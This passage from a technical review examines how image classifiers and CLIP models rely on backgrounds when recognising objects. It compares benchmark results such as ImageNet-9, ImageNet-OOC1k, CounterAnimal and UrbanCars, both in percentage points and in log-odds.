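Among the networks trained on the nine classes, the gap falls from 22 points to about 13 as accuracy rises, but in log-odds it stays between 1.00 and 1.06. Their accuracy on backgrounds alone rises from 41.5% to 45.7%. This is the pattern to expect if the background affects the best of these networks about as much as the worst, but the best gets more from the object and so answers correctly more often when object and background conflict.

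The networks trained on all of ImageNet fit the pattern less well. From the least to the most accurate network, the gap shrinks from 13.6 to 7.8 points, but only from 0.59 to 0.52 in log-odds. One network in between has a log-odds gap of 0.37, and five networks are too few to establish a trend. The conversion to log-odds is also approximate, because it uses average accuracies rather than the model's confidence in each picture.

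Xiao and colleagues took the shrinking gap as a sign that better models are more robust to misleading backgrounds. The models' answers are more robust, but if the models relied less on context, their accuracy on backgrounds alone would also fall, and it rose.

Xiao and colleagues compared a network's answers on each original picture with its answers on the object and background separately. An ordinary network needed the background to get about 35% of the pictures right, while the background misled it on only about 3%. On typical photographs, a network therefore gains much more from using the background than it loses, which may be why training does not remove the use of backgrounds.

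Average accuracy also hides how much backgrounds differ in their power to mislead the network. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the network answer with the background's class. The most misleading insect backgrounds had this effect on up to 52% of non-insect objects, while others rarely did. We would expect such uneven effects if a scene's influence depends on how often it appeared with one class in training.

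### More pictures, finer classes and random backgrounds

Xiao and colleagues tried several ways of shrinking the gap. They trained networks on sets from a quarter to four times the size of ImageNet-9's training set, all with the same classes. Larger sets improved accuracy on every version of the test but hardly changed the gap. Dividing the nine classes into 144 finer ones, which might make a network use more detail from the animal, reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, to 13.3.

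Data had a larger effect in another pair of their networks, where training on about four times as many pictures reduced the gap from 20.2 to 14.3 percentage points. In log-odds, however, the gap rose slightly, from 0.89 to 1.06. The extra pictures made the network better at recognizing objects but no less dependent on backgrounds, as we should expect when they come from the same source as the original ones.

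Changing the pairings had a much larger effect. Xiao and colleagues' network trained on random-class backgrounds scored almost the same on same-class pictures (71.3%) as on random-class ones (71.5%). It scored 73.2% on the original pictures, compared with 86.0% for the network trained on originals. Another network, trained on pictures whose background always came from the next class, scored 78.1% on new pictures edited in the same way but only 48.5% on pictures whose background matched the object. It had learned to use the background, but it relied on the pairings in its training data instead of the usual ones.

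These results support the broader coverage explanation on one point, that the pairings of objects with backgrounds in the training data matter more than the number of images. They do not show how far the benefit extends, because the training that closed the gap randomized every background.

The ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet had a gap of 6.0 points and a background-only accuracy of 17.8%, compared with 14.3 points and 43.6% for the ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes. Neither the finer classes nor the larger number of pictures explained the difference, and Xiao and colleagues suggested that the pictures of other classes might. Those pictures could help because ImageNet's other 630 classes include things like park benches and rain barrels, so grass is no longer a sign only of animals. But part of the difference in background-only accuracy may arise because a network with 1,000 classes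 has more possible answers. It can call an empty coast "seashore", which is not one of the nine.

### Larger backbones and larger pretraining sets

Comparing models of different sizes trained on the same pictures rules out broader training data as an explanation. *Delving Deep into the Generalization of Vision Transformers under Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) makes this comparison for Vision Transformers, networks that divide a picture into small square patches and pass information between them over many layers. All the models were trained only on ImageNet. The larger ones had smaller accuracy gaps between same-class and random-class backgrounds, and between same-class and next-class backgrounds.

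Zhang and colleagues concluded that larger transformers learn representations that depend less on the background. Because they measured the gaps in percentage points, the same trend could also appear if larger models got stronger evidence from the object. Their conclusion fits better with the fact that their largest model lost about 2 points less on the edited pictures than the next largest, although the two had almost the same accuracy on ordinary pictures. When they trained a convolutional network (the older type of image network, such as ResNet) on more heavily altered copies of its training pictures, it became more accurate on the edited tests, but its background gap grew.

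Larger transformers also get more from backgrounds alone. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) covered either the object or its surroundings and measured how often the right class was among the model's top five answers. With only the background visible, this happened for 31.6% of pictures with a base-sized model and 33.7% with a large one. With only the object visible, the figures were 95.6% and 96.2%. The study separated objects from backgrounds with rectangular boxes, so some background probably remained in the object pictures.

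More pretraining data has no consistent effect on the gap. In *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, Paul and Chen (2021) compared two models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the full ImageNet collection, with an ordinary ResNet-50. The log-odds are again converted from the published accuracies.

| Model | Same-class | Random-class | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.2 | 78.9 | 7.3 | 0.51 |
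| ViT-L/16, a large Vision Transformer | 88.5 | 81.7 | 6.8 | 0.54 |
| BiT, a large convolutional network | 81.2 | 76.6 | 4.6 | 0.28 |

The transformer has a smaller gap than the ResNet-50 in points but a slightly larger one in log-odds. BiT has by far the smallest gap but also the lowest accuracy on both kinds of pasted picture. Paul and Chen also report results on a public challenge that accompanies ImageNet-9 and tests how vulnerable each object is to a change of background. BiT scores 3.8%, the transformer 20.0% and the ResNet-50 22.3%, so a small gap can go with poor results on difficult backgrounds.

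### Grading how unusual a background is

ImageNet-9 treats all random backgrounds alike, although a dog is less out of place against a background from a wolf photo than against one from a fish photo. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) replaced the two categories of background with a scale of how out of place the object is. To build their benchmark, ImageNet-OOC1k, Bersch and colleagues removed the object from 1,137 ImageNet scenes, filled the gap with an image-editing program and checked each result by eye. The benchmark also contains 12,321 cutouts of objects from 918 classes, which researchers can paste into any scene.

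To measure how well an object suits a scene, Bersch and colleagues used the last layers of ten ImageNet classifiers. This layer holds a list of numbers, or weights, for each class, and classes that a network treats as similar have similar lists. For every pair of classes in each classifier, they calculated

distance = 1 − cos(weights of class 1, weights of class 2).

The researchers put the distances from the ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them. For each scene, they ranked all the classes by their average distance from the original object's class. For a hen, the nearest classes are other birds.

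Bersch and colleagues tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, transformers and one CLIP model, on 953,862 pictures made from 260 of the scenes. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points, and by 14.5 on average, from the 25 nearest ranks to the 25 farthest. Even the nearest objects sit on a pasted background, so the fall excludes the effect of pasting, as in the same-class control. Accuracy declined steadily across the whole range, with no threshold. In a regression on single pictures, each additional 100 ranks multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 0.96, and the slope was negative for every model.

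The effect varied widely between scenes. Accuracy fell with distance for 184 of the 260 scenes and rose for the other 76. Most of the scenes with a strong negative effect showed nature, while human environments more often had weak or positive effects. Bersch and colleagues suggest that human environments are more varied and so create weaker expectations about what belongs in them. If so, the difference fits the broader-coverage explanation, which predicts that scenes that appear with many objects have less influence. They did not count the objects that appear with each scene in any training set, so this remains a hypothesis.

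When the object was missing from the scene, six representative models still named it 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 classes. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the right one, almost nine times as many as in a comparison with shuffled labels. Accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower for objects on plain black, white or noisy backgrounds than for the original photographs.

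### CLIP, model size and pretraining data

CLIP's accuracy on the pasted objects fell with distance much as the other models' did. It named fewer of the missing objects than most of them, which on its own might suggest that it uses the context less, but it still scored well above chance. Bersch and colleagues conclude that learning from language does not remove the reliance on context.

The paper does not give CLIP's slope separately, but the average slope was −0.00038 in log-odds per rank and the flattest was −0.00028. Even if the flattest slope was CLIP's, the effect of distance on CLIP would be about three quarters of the average. Pretraining on 400 million web pictures may therefore have lowered CLIP's dependence on context somewhat, but it cannot have removed most of it. CLIP's low score on empty scenes could have a simpler cause, since this CLIP model was also much less accurate than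 the other models on the pasted pictures.

The result fits the broader coverage explanation reasonably well. Many of the pairings in ImageNet-OOC1k must be rare on the web too, so having seen objects in many settings would help a model little with them. The result fits reduced context use poorly, at least if that means giving less weight to every kind of background. But it comes from a single CLIP model.

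Bersch and colleagues did not compare the models by size or pretraining data, but their appendices allow a rough comparison of three Vision Transformers, using the fall in accuracy when other classifiers' weights determine the ranking. The conversion to log-odds, which is also not theirs, assumes that accuracy starts above the model's average by half of the fall and ends below it by the same amount.

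| Model | Average accuracy on 75,000 pasted pictures (%) | Fall in points | Approximate fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (ViT-S/16) | 46.3 | 14.2 | 0.58 |
| Base (ViT-B/16) | 57.2 | 8.8 | 0.36 |
| Large (ViT-L/16) | 58.7 | 9.4 | 0.39 |

Distance affects the base model less than the small model, even in log-odds, which stronger object evidence alone would not explain. The large model has about three and a half times as many parameters as the base model but shows no further reduction. The deeper ResNet-101 also shows no reduction compared with ResNet-50, with falls of 10.9 and 10.5 points respectively. If size reduces the use of context, the effect seems to level off early, and differences in how these transformers were trained may explain part of this pattern.

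The appendices' only evidence on pretraining data is a comparison of model families. Six ResNets and EfficientNets that were not used to define the distance lost 17.2 points on average, while 21 models from other families, including CLIP and the transformers BEiT and DeiT, lost 13.3. These families differ in architecture and training method as well as in data, so the 4-point difference is weak evidence about the effect of pretraining data.

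### Errors in which the patches identify the object

A model may misname an object on a strange background because it never detects the object or because the background outweighs it. Bersch and colleagues examined this in several Vision Transformers, mainly the base model, which divides a picture into 196 patches. The model bases its final answer on a summary element, called the CLS token, that collects information from the patches. The researchers also applied the model's last classification step to each patch to see which class that patch favored. They called an error "found but lost" if at least 20 patches favored the right class.

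Such errors occurred in 14.1% of 75,000 pasted pictures and made up about a third of the model's errors. In 98.7% of these errors, the right class was among the model's five best answers, typically second. About 54 patches favored the object at the end in these errors, compared with 142 in the clearest correct answers. In the last layer, the patches moved further towards the right class while the CLS token moved away from it.

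To test whether the information was still usable, Bersch and colleagues swapped the model's first and second answers when their scores were close, the patches favoring the second answer formed a tighter cluster, and the two classes were dissimilar. This corrected 4,277 of the found-but-lost errors but made 456 right answers wrong, raising accuracy by 5.7 points. They chose these conditions using the same pictures, so the gain is probably overestimated. Under the same conditions, four other transformers gained only 0.9 to 1.9 points.

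Found-but-lost errors seem to happen because the model adds up evidence for and against each class, and another class gets a higher total even though the model has recognized the object. They show that a model can have good evidence about the object without being able to disregard its surroundings. These errors made up about 11% of the small model's errors, 33% of the base model's and 20% of the large model's, so their share did not rise or fall steadily with model size.

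They also explain only a small part of the decline with distance. Most of the additional errors at greater distances occurred when fewer than 20 patches favored the object. If the background caused these errors, it must have weakened the evidence from the object itself, perhaps because the patches exchange information before the model classifies them. The additive formula leaves out this effect because it assumes that *s* is the same for every background.

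### Limits of edited pictures

Bersch and colleagues checked whether something other than the mismatch could explain the decline, such as objects being smaller at greater distances. They measured 18 properties of the edited pictures, including position and size, and none had a correlation with distance above 0.027. When they also adjusted for some backgrounds and cutouts being harder than others, the average decline shrank from 14.5 to 9.9 points. About a third of the decline therefore reflects which cutouts were placed at greater distances, but a decline remained in all 35 models. Sharp edges around the objects made almost no difference to the slope.

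The distance measure is harder to defend because it comes from image classifiers, eight of which were also among the tested models. Bersch and colleagues found a similar decline in accuracy in models that were not used to define the distance. They also found it when they took distances from three networks trained without labels, to which they had added an ImageNet classification layer. But when they used the visual similarity of example pictures or the classes' positions in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, accuracy first fell and then rose again.

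This makes the result narrower than a general finding that stranger backgrounds are harder. Classifiers trained on ImageNet learn backgrounds too, so two classes may have similar weights partly because their pictures share scenes. A short distance could then mean that the new object often appears in scenes like this one, and the measure would reflect which objects and scenes appeared together in training more than similarity in meaning. Bersch and colleagues did not test whether the measure agrees with human judgments of similarity.

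Edited tests also mix plausible pairings with absurd ones. ImageNet-OOC1k combines every scene with the same 918 classes and places the objects at random, so a dog can appear on a sofa or in the sky. *Noise or Signal* chose random backgrounds without regard to plausibility, and *Concept Regions Matter* applied each of its generated backgrounds to all 33 of its classes, including submarines and sofas. Some of these pairings appear in no photograph, so a model could do badly on them and still cope well with the unusual settings that people do photograph.

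A swap that leaves the answer unchanged does not prove that the model ignores the background. *DECAF* (You, 2026) tested 72 models on ImageNet-9 and selected pairs in which changing a same-class background to a random-class one barely altered the model's score. For some of these pairs, distorting the background in other ways still changed the model's answer or confidence considerably.

You also revealed the two pictures of each pair step by step from the same blurred image and added up the differences in the model's score along the way. The total was almost 80% larger when you revealed the pictures region by region than when you sharpened them gradually as a whole, although both methods ended with the same pictures. The correlation between the two methods' rankings of the models was 0.17. The background gap avoids this problem because it compares only finished pictures, but it measures the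 effect of one change and may miss a dependence on others.

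## Audits of released models on objects in unusual settings

Real photographs of animals in unusual places don't have the cutting marks or impossible pairings of animal and background found in edited pictures. Laboratories have released hundreds of CLIP models, and researchers can test them all on such photographs without training any themselves.

Two audits of released models tried to separate the effects of backbone size and data size and reached different conclusions. Wang and colleagues found that larger backbones cope better with unusual backgrounds and that more training data does not help by itself. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, found that models trained on more data did better on pictures with misleading contexts, while backbone size made almost no difference.

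### How CounterAnimal sorts its photographs

For their CounterAnimal test, Wang and colleagues chose animals from ImageNet's classes and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 pictures of each from the iNaturalist website. They removed pictures by hand if they were mislabeled or unclear, or if the animal was mostly hidden or too small in the frame. Then they labeled each background as one of 14 types, such as snow, grass, water, sky or road.

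Wang and colleagues used a single CLIP model for the final sorting. It was a ViT-B/32, a base-sized Vision Transformer with patches 32 pixels wide, trained on 400 million LAION image-text pairs. They measured its accuracy on each type of background, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as possible answers, and kept an animal if accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became that animal's "easy" group, and the one with the lowest became its "hard" group.

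The dataset contains 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs across 45 animal classes. Accuracy was lower on the hard photographs, falling from 97.6% on snow to 70.9% on grass for polar bears, from 87.8% in the sky to 41.8% in trees for vultures, and from 56.9% on earth to 17.0% in a person's hand for dung beetles.

Wang and colleagues then compared the average accuracy of other released models on the easy and hard groups of the same photographs. All the CLIP models did worse on the hard group. Among those with backbones trained on LAION's 2 billion pairs, the drop shrank from 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for ViT-bigG/14, the largest model. Increasing the training data from 400 million LAION pairs to 2 billion reduced the drop much less, from 20.9 to 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 and from 17.6 to 16.0 for ViT-L/14.

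Strict filtering seemed to help more. DFN-2B contains 2 billion pairs selected by a network trained to recognize good ones. Accuracy fell by 14.4 points for a ViT-B/16 trained on it and by 10.2 for a ViT-L/14. ImageNet classifiers also did well, and the ViT-B/16 fell by 10.0 points. On this test, CLIP appeared less robust to unusual backgrounds than models trained on far fewer pictures.

### The effect of choosing photographs with one model

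Sorting backgrounds by a model's accuracy guarantees a large drop for that model. If its accuracy varies between backgrounds partly by chance, choosing its best and worst background for each animal makes some of that chance variation look like an effect of the background. The model used for sorting dropped 30.2 points, compared with 24.2 for a model with the same backbone trained on LAION's 2 billion pairs. Wang and colleagues left out the sorting model's backbone and training set when they examined the effects of size.

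That does not fully solve the problem, because the other models resemble the sorting model to different degrees. A model trained on similar web pictures probably makes mistakes on the same backgrounds, while an ImageNet classifier may make mistakes on different ones. The test would then underestimate how much the ImageNet classifier relies on backgrounds.

Wang and colleagues checked this by repeating the procedure with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 as the sorting model, which produced a new test named CounterAnimal-I. The hard background for ostriches changed from water to rock. The table compares three models with the same ViT-B/16 backbone on both tests. The log-odds are converted from Wang and colleagues' average accuracies and are not their own figures.

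| Training data | CounterAnimal: drop in points | In log-odds | CounterAnimal-I: drop in points | In log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, with class labels | 10.0 | 0.63 | 18.4 | 1.05 |
| LAION-2B, with captions | 20.0 | 0.88 | 16.5 | 0.70 |
| DataComp-1B, with captions | 16.1 | 0.82 | 16.2 | 0.81 |

The ImageNet classifier has the smallest drop on the first test and the largest on the second, so neither test can show which kind of training makes a model use the background less in general. The results do suggest that which backgrounds mislead a model depends on its training data. The LAION-2B model was not used to sort the photographs for either test, yet it had more trouble with the backgrounds that confused another LAION model than with those that confused an ImageNet model.

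This favors broader training data over a general reduction in context use as the explanation. A model that gave little weight to any background would have a small gap on both tests, and none of the three models does.

Wang and colleagues also looked for the hard backgrounds in web data, the closest anyone has come to counting object-background pairings there. For each animal, they used a search tool to retrieve the 100 pictures that best matched its name from LAION's 5 billion, excluded cartoons and unclear pictures, and counted the backgrounds. They found 17 polar bears on snow and one on grass. Among the 44 classes they list, the easy background was more common in 36, the hard one in 7, and the two were equally common in one.

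If the drop came only from the rarity of the hard background, the 7 exceptions, which include the arctic fox, the scorpion and the beaver, should show little or none. But averaging Wang and colleagues' results for the ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B gives a drop of about 24 points for these 7 animals, the same as for all 45. The counts are small, come from the best matches to a name rather than a random sample of the collection, and cover only the animal itself. Grass makes a polar bear harder to identify when the animals it could be mistaken for are often on grass, and nobody has counted the backgrounds of those animals.

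An unusual setting can also change how the animal looks. For flamingos and pelicans, the easy background is water and the hard one is sky, so the hard photographs probably show many birds in flight. A whiptail lizard held by a person is likely to be partly covered by fingers. If so, the drop in accuracy reflects a less recognizable animal as well as a misleading background. Attribution studies have raised the same doubt.

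### Whether matching captions gives any protection

Wang and colleagues argue that CLIP's training objective adds no robustness of its own. Part of the argument is the proof, mentioned earlier, about a simplified model with one object cue and one background cue. Let the object cue have strength 1 and spread *σ*, and the background cue strength *μ* and spread *τ*. If the background agrees with the caption in a share *p* of the training pictures, the error on pictures where it disagrees is at least

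1 − Φ(*κ*), where *κ* = (*σ*² + 2 − 2*μp*) / √((1 + *σ*²)²*σ*² + (2*μp* − 1)²*τ*²).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the bound holds up to terms that vanish as the training set grows. The proof requires *p* to be close to 1, *τ* to be smaller than *σ*, and *μ* to be at least (*σ*² + 2)/2. With *σ* = 1, *μ* = 2, *τ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.95, *κ* is −0.33 and the model gets at least 63% of the conflicting pictures wrong. For pictures with a matching background, the corresponding formula gives about 98% accuracy.

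The proof does not show that ordinary training would produce an equally strong shortcut, so that part of the argument depends on experiments. Wang and colleagues made a dataset called ColoredCOCO, with nine classes of objects on colored backgrounds. In training, 80% of the pictures in each class had the same background color, and in the test the classes appeared on other colors. Before any training on this dataset, OpenAI's ViT-B/16 scored 73.1% on pictures with the training colors and 71.2% on the others. The table shows the results after further training.

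| Further training of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 | Training colors (%) | Other colors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching captions that name the object | 97.9 | 21.0 |
| Matching captions that name the object and the color | 97.1 | 1.7 |
| Ordinary training with class labels | 94.8 | 1.3 |

All three methods taught the model to rely on the color. Captions that named the color did not help the model separate the color from the object, which counts against the idea that CLIP copes better because captions mention backgrounds. The 21% in the first row is weak evidence of partial protection, because the same training left OpenAI's ResNet-50 with only 0.8%.

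Because CLIP's text network might understand the captions poorly, Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with colored digits and a perfect encoding of both digit and color. CLIP-style and ordinary training gave similar results, each doing slightly better in some cases.

These experiments fit Fang and colleagues' finding that the training data matters more than the objective. But they used small datasets with one deliberately strong shortcut, so they cannot show how much a model learns to use backgrounds when trained on billions of mixed web images.

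### The drops in log-odds

A larger backbone usually recognizes animals better on any background. As in the polar bear example, that alone shrinks the accuracy gap in percentage points, even if the background's influence stays the same. Wang and colleagues checked for this using effective robustness and still found that larger backbones and better data helped more than simply adding data. But effective robustness relies on a straight line fitted across many models, which does not directly measure how much the background affects each model's answers.

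The log-odds in the table are this report's calculations from their average accuracies. The last column repeats the calculation for the photographs that the ImageNet model sorted.

| Backbone and training data | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Drop in points | Gap in log-odds | Gap in log-odds on CounterAnimal-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
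| ViT-H/14, LAION-2B | 85.7 | 73.1 | 12.6 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| ViT-G/14, LAION-2B | 86.8 | 73.3 | 13.5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 73.1 | 56.6 | 16.5 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

The accuracy drop in percentage points almost halves from the smallest to the largest LAION-2B backbone, but the log-odds gap falls by only about 15%, from 0.88 to 0.75. For the two OpenAI transformers, the accuracy drop shrinks slightly but the log-odds gap rises from 0.73 to 0.90. On CounterAnimal-I, the LAION-2B log-odds gap is larger for the largest backbone than for the smallest, and the OpenAI gap hardly changes.

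Stronger object evidence best explains this pattern. The larger models recognize the animal more reliably, so a misleading background causes fewer errors, although it shifts the odds by about as much as it does in smaller models. Broader training data cannot explain a difference between backbones trained on the same pictures, and a large reduction in context use would have lowered the log-odds gap on both tests.

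The evidence for this is weak, and some results suggest the opposite. The gap for OpenAI's ResNets declines more clearly on CounterAnimal, from 0.95 for the smallest model to 0.70 for the largest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on CounterAnimal-I. The wording of the labels also affects the gap. When Wang and colleagues averaged 80 wordings instead of using one, the LAION-2B gap was 0.72 for ViT-B/16, 0.80 for ViT-L/14 and 0.71 for ViT-H/14, which leaves no trend with model size. The conversion also starts from averages over 45 animals, some of which a model almost always gets right and others almost never, so a small change in the gap may not mean anything.

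Filtering the training data also appears to help less when the drop is measured in log-odds. For ViT-B/16, switching from LAION-2B to DFN-2B cuts the drop from 20.0 to 14.4 points, but the log-odds gap only falls from 0.88 to 0.86. For ViT-L/14, the gap is 0.86 with both datasets. DataComp-1B, another filtered collection, does a little better, with gaps of 0.82 and 0.74 for the two models. Most of the benefit of the curated data on this test therefore seems to come from better recognition of animals in general.

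Converting to log-odds can also reveal an effect that percentage points hide. Wang and colleagues tested a ViT-B/32 trained on only 14 million DataComp pairs, and its accuracy dropped 14.3 points from the easy photographs to the hard ones. The same backbone trained on the full collection dropped 22.2 points. The weaker model dropped less because it had little accuracy to lose, scoring only 25.9% on the easy photographs and 11.7% on the hard ones. In log-odds, the gaps are 0.98 for the weaker model and 1.00 for the stronger one. About 100 times as much data from the same source made the model far better at naming animals, but the background affected it as much as before.

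### The audit of 194 models

Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 models from OpenCLIP, a public repository of CLIP-type models, using only zero-shot classification. The models have 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and were trained on 24 datasets of 13 million to 12.8 billion image-text pairs.

The audits' main measure was worst-group accuracy. Researchers group the test images by correct label and context, calculate the accuracy for each group, and report the lowest. A model that correctly identifies nearly all waterbirds on water but only 40% of waterbirds on land has a worst-group accuracy of at most 40%, however high its average accuracy is.

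The test most relevant to backgrounds was UrbanCars, which Li (2022) introduced in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* to study several shortcuts at once. Each picture shows an urban car, such as a sedan, or a country car, such as a pickup, against a city or countryside background. A second pasted object, such as a traffic light or a cow, also suggests one setting or the other. These combinations make eight groups, and in the hardest ones, both the background and the object suggest the wrong type of car.

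A second test, CelebA, has only one shortcut. The model decides whether a celebrity's hair is blonde, and gender is the misleading cue because few of the blonde celebrities are men.

Sarridis and colleagues used the Spearman correlation to compare the models' ranking by size with their ranking by performance. The correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
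|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training pairs | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models usually did better on ImageNet, but size barely predicted how well they did on UrbanCars. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies of 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2% on UrbanCars.

Many properties of released models vary together, so Sarridis and colleagues also found 11 sets of models that differed only in the size of the backbone. Pairing every larger model with every smaller one in the same set gave 26 comparisons. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of them, by 2.6 points on average. On UrbanCars it scored 4.2 points lower on average, but it did better in 12 comparisons, worse in 13 and the same in one.

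The average combines model families with different results. Nine of the 26 comparisons involve SigLIP or SigLIP2, two families from Google that use a different training objective from CLIP's. In the published scores, the larger model loses about 15 points on average in these nine comparisons and gains about 1.5 points in the other 17. The 26 comparisons are not independent, because one unusually good or bad model can affect several of them. For example, the SigLIP2 model with a large backbone scored 34.4% at a resolution of 256 pixels, compared with 82.4% for the base-sized model and 50.4% for the largest, and it appears in two of the nine SigLIP comparisons.

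Sarridis and colleagues concluded that training data was the more reliable influence. Models trained on the curated dataset DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% on the worst group of UrbanCars, while those trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which the researchers describe as unfiltered, averaged 54.1%. This is the largest effect of curation they report. *Data Matters Most* (2025), an audit of social bias in similar models, also found that the source of the training data was the main influence.

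### Possible reasons for the disagreement

CounterAnimal compares the same animal on two backgrounds, so anything that makes a model favor or avoid that animal's name in general affects both accuracies. Worst-group accuracy has no such comparison. Suppose a pickup in a picture adds 3.0 to a model's log-odds for the country type, while a city background and a traffic light each subtract 1.0. The total is +1.0, and the model gives the right answer a probability of 73%. If the wording of the labels also favors urban cars by 1.5, the total is −0.5 and the probability falls to 38%. The model's worst-group accuracy will then be much lower, even though it uses context no more than before.

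Such accidental preferences could explain why the UrbanCars scores vary erratically. For the MetaCLIP2 models, raising the resolution from 224 to 378 pixels increased one backbone's score from 46.1% to 76.8% but reduced a larger one's from 52.0% to 31.2%. Random variation in the test pictures is unlikely to explain changes this large. Most of the reported scores are multiples of 0.8 points, which suggests that each group had 125 pictures, and the standard error of a score near 60% would then be about 4 points.

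Prompts matter for the same reason. Sarridis and colleagues used a few car names in the template "a photo of a {subtype} car", including "compact" and "sedan" for urban cars and "truck" and "jeep" for country cars. They avoided the words "urban" and "country", which would have pointed directly to the background. When they repeated the test with 80 templates, the correlation between parameters and worst-group accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19, a value they treat as statistically significant elsewhere in the same analysis. The correlation with data size also rose, from 0.41 to 0.49, so data size still predicted worst-group accuracy better than model size did.

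The difference in task is probably more important. CounterAnimal changes only the background, while the worst group in UrbanCars usually combines a misleading background with a misleading object. Two shortcuts together can reduce accuracy much more than their separate effects suggest. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports that a ResNet-50 trained on UrbanCars itself scored 98.5% on pictures like those in training. According to Li, the training pictures are balanced between the two car types but not between contexts. Accuracy was 8.3 points lower when only the background conflicted with the car, 10.1 when only the accompanying object did, and 61.4 when both did.

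Adding the separate effects of the two shortcuts explains most of the last figure, without any special interaction between them. Converted to log-odds, the three drops are about 2.0, 2.2 and 4.7, so the combined effect is only slightly larger than the sum of the other two. The first shortcut uses up most of the model's margin, and the second is then enough to make it misclassify the image. A zero-shot model is not trained on UrbanCars, so its shortcuts come from web data, but two misleading cues would add up in the same way.

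Sarridis and colleagues' results for separate kinds of picture support this explanation. The table gives the correlation of size with accuracy on each kind.

| UrbanCars pictures | Number of parameters | Number of training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Background and object both match the car | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Only the background conflicts | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Only the accompanying object conflicts | 0.25 | 0.50 |
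| Both conflict | 0.16 | 0.54 |

When only the background conflicts, larger models outperform smaller ones almost as consistently as they do on ordinary pictures. This agrees with CounterAnimal, which tests the same situation. The benefit of size weakens mainly when an accompanying object is misleading. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models become better at exploiting context. A larger model may recognize both the pickup and the misleading cow better, so its size brings little advantage. They did not test the larger models on the cow alone, so this remains a guess, though it would fit the earlier finding that more accurate ImageNet networks classify more backgrounds correctly.

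### Data size and curation

The apparent disagreement about data depends partly on which datasets the averages include. Sarridis and colleagues tested models trained on as few as 13 million pairs, and some of these models had barely learned to recognize anything. The models trained on CommonPool-13M, a small sample of unfiltered web data, averaged 3.8% on ImageNet and 21.2% on the worst group of UrbanCars. Increasing this data to 128 million and then 1 billion pairs raised the worst-group average to 40.7% and 62.0%, but at 12.8 billion pairs it was 60.8%.

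Models trained on LAION plateau similarly, averaging 60.3% with 400 million training pairs and 62.2% with 2 billion. These averages are only a rough guide because they cover different mixtures of backbones, but they suggest that much of the correlation with data size comes from the difference between very weak models and competent ones. Wang and colleagues' main comparisons started at 400 million pairs, and beyond that size, extra data from the same source seems to add little on either test.

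The 25-point benefit of curation is also hard to separate from other differences. The paper that introduced DFNDR-2B also introduced MobileCLIP2, a family of models that leads the UrbanCars ranking with an average of 80.1%. Its design and training may therefore account for part of the dataset's score. Other pairs of datasets show little or no benefit:

| Less filtered dataset | UrbanCars worst group (%) | Curated dataset of similar size | UrbanCars worst group (%) |
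|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPool-1B | 62.0 | DataComp-1B | 62.0 |
| LAION-2B | 62.2 | DFN-2B | 62.8 |
| LAION-400M | 60.3 | MetaCLIP-400M | 47.5 |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | 54.1 | DFNDR-2B | 78.7 |

The first row is the most informative, because DataComp-1B is a filtered version of the same kind of web data as CommonPool-1B. Accuracy on ImageNet was 77.3% with the filtered data and 54.0% with CommonPool-1B, but accuracy on the worst group of UrbanCars was the same. Sarridis and colleagues also compared seven sets of models that differed only in their training data. Models trained on curated and larger datasets tended to do better, though the size of the benefit varied with the architecture.

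The audits agree more closely on patch size, which determines how finely a backbone divides the image. In seven matched comparisons, Sarridis and colleagues found that using 32-pixel instead of 16-pixel patches lowered UrbanCars worst-group accuracy by an average of 6.8 points. On CounterAnimal, ViT-B/32 models also had larger log-odds gaps than ViT-B/16 models trained on the same data, at 1.04 compared with 0.88 for LAION-2B and 0.98 compared with 0.73 for OpenAI's data. Part of this difference may arise because the photographs were sorted with a ViT-B/32, but the ViT-B/32 models also had the larger gap on CounterAnimal-I for both datasets. Smaller patches may help a network separate the object from its surroundings. This would be a real reduction in context use, but it would depend more on input resolution than on the number of parameters.

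## Attribution of errors to object or background

Attribution methods can help separate errors caused by a misleading background from errors with other causes, such as an unusual pose. In the notation of the polar bear example, they are meant to measure *s* and *w* × *b* separately within a single picture.

### Gradients, attention and masking

Most attribution methods produce a heat map in which the parts of the image that matter more to the model's answer are brighter. They differ in how they measure each part's importance.

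Gradient methods calculate how much the score for a label would change if a value inside the network changed slightly. Grad-CAM uses these gradients to make a coarse map of the image, and Grad-ECLIP adapts the idea to models that match images with text.

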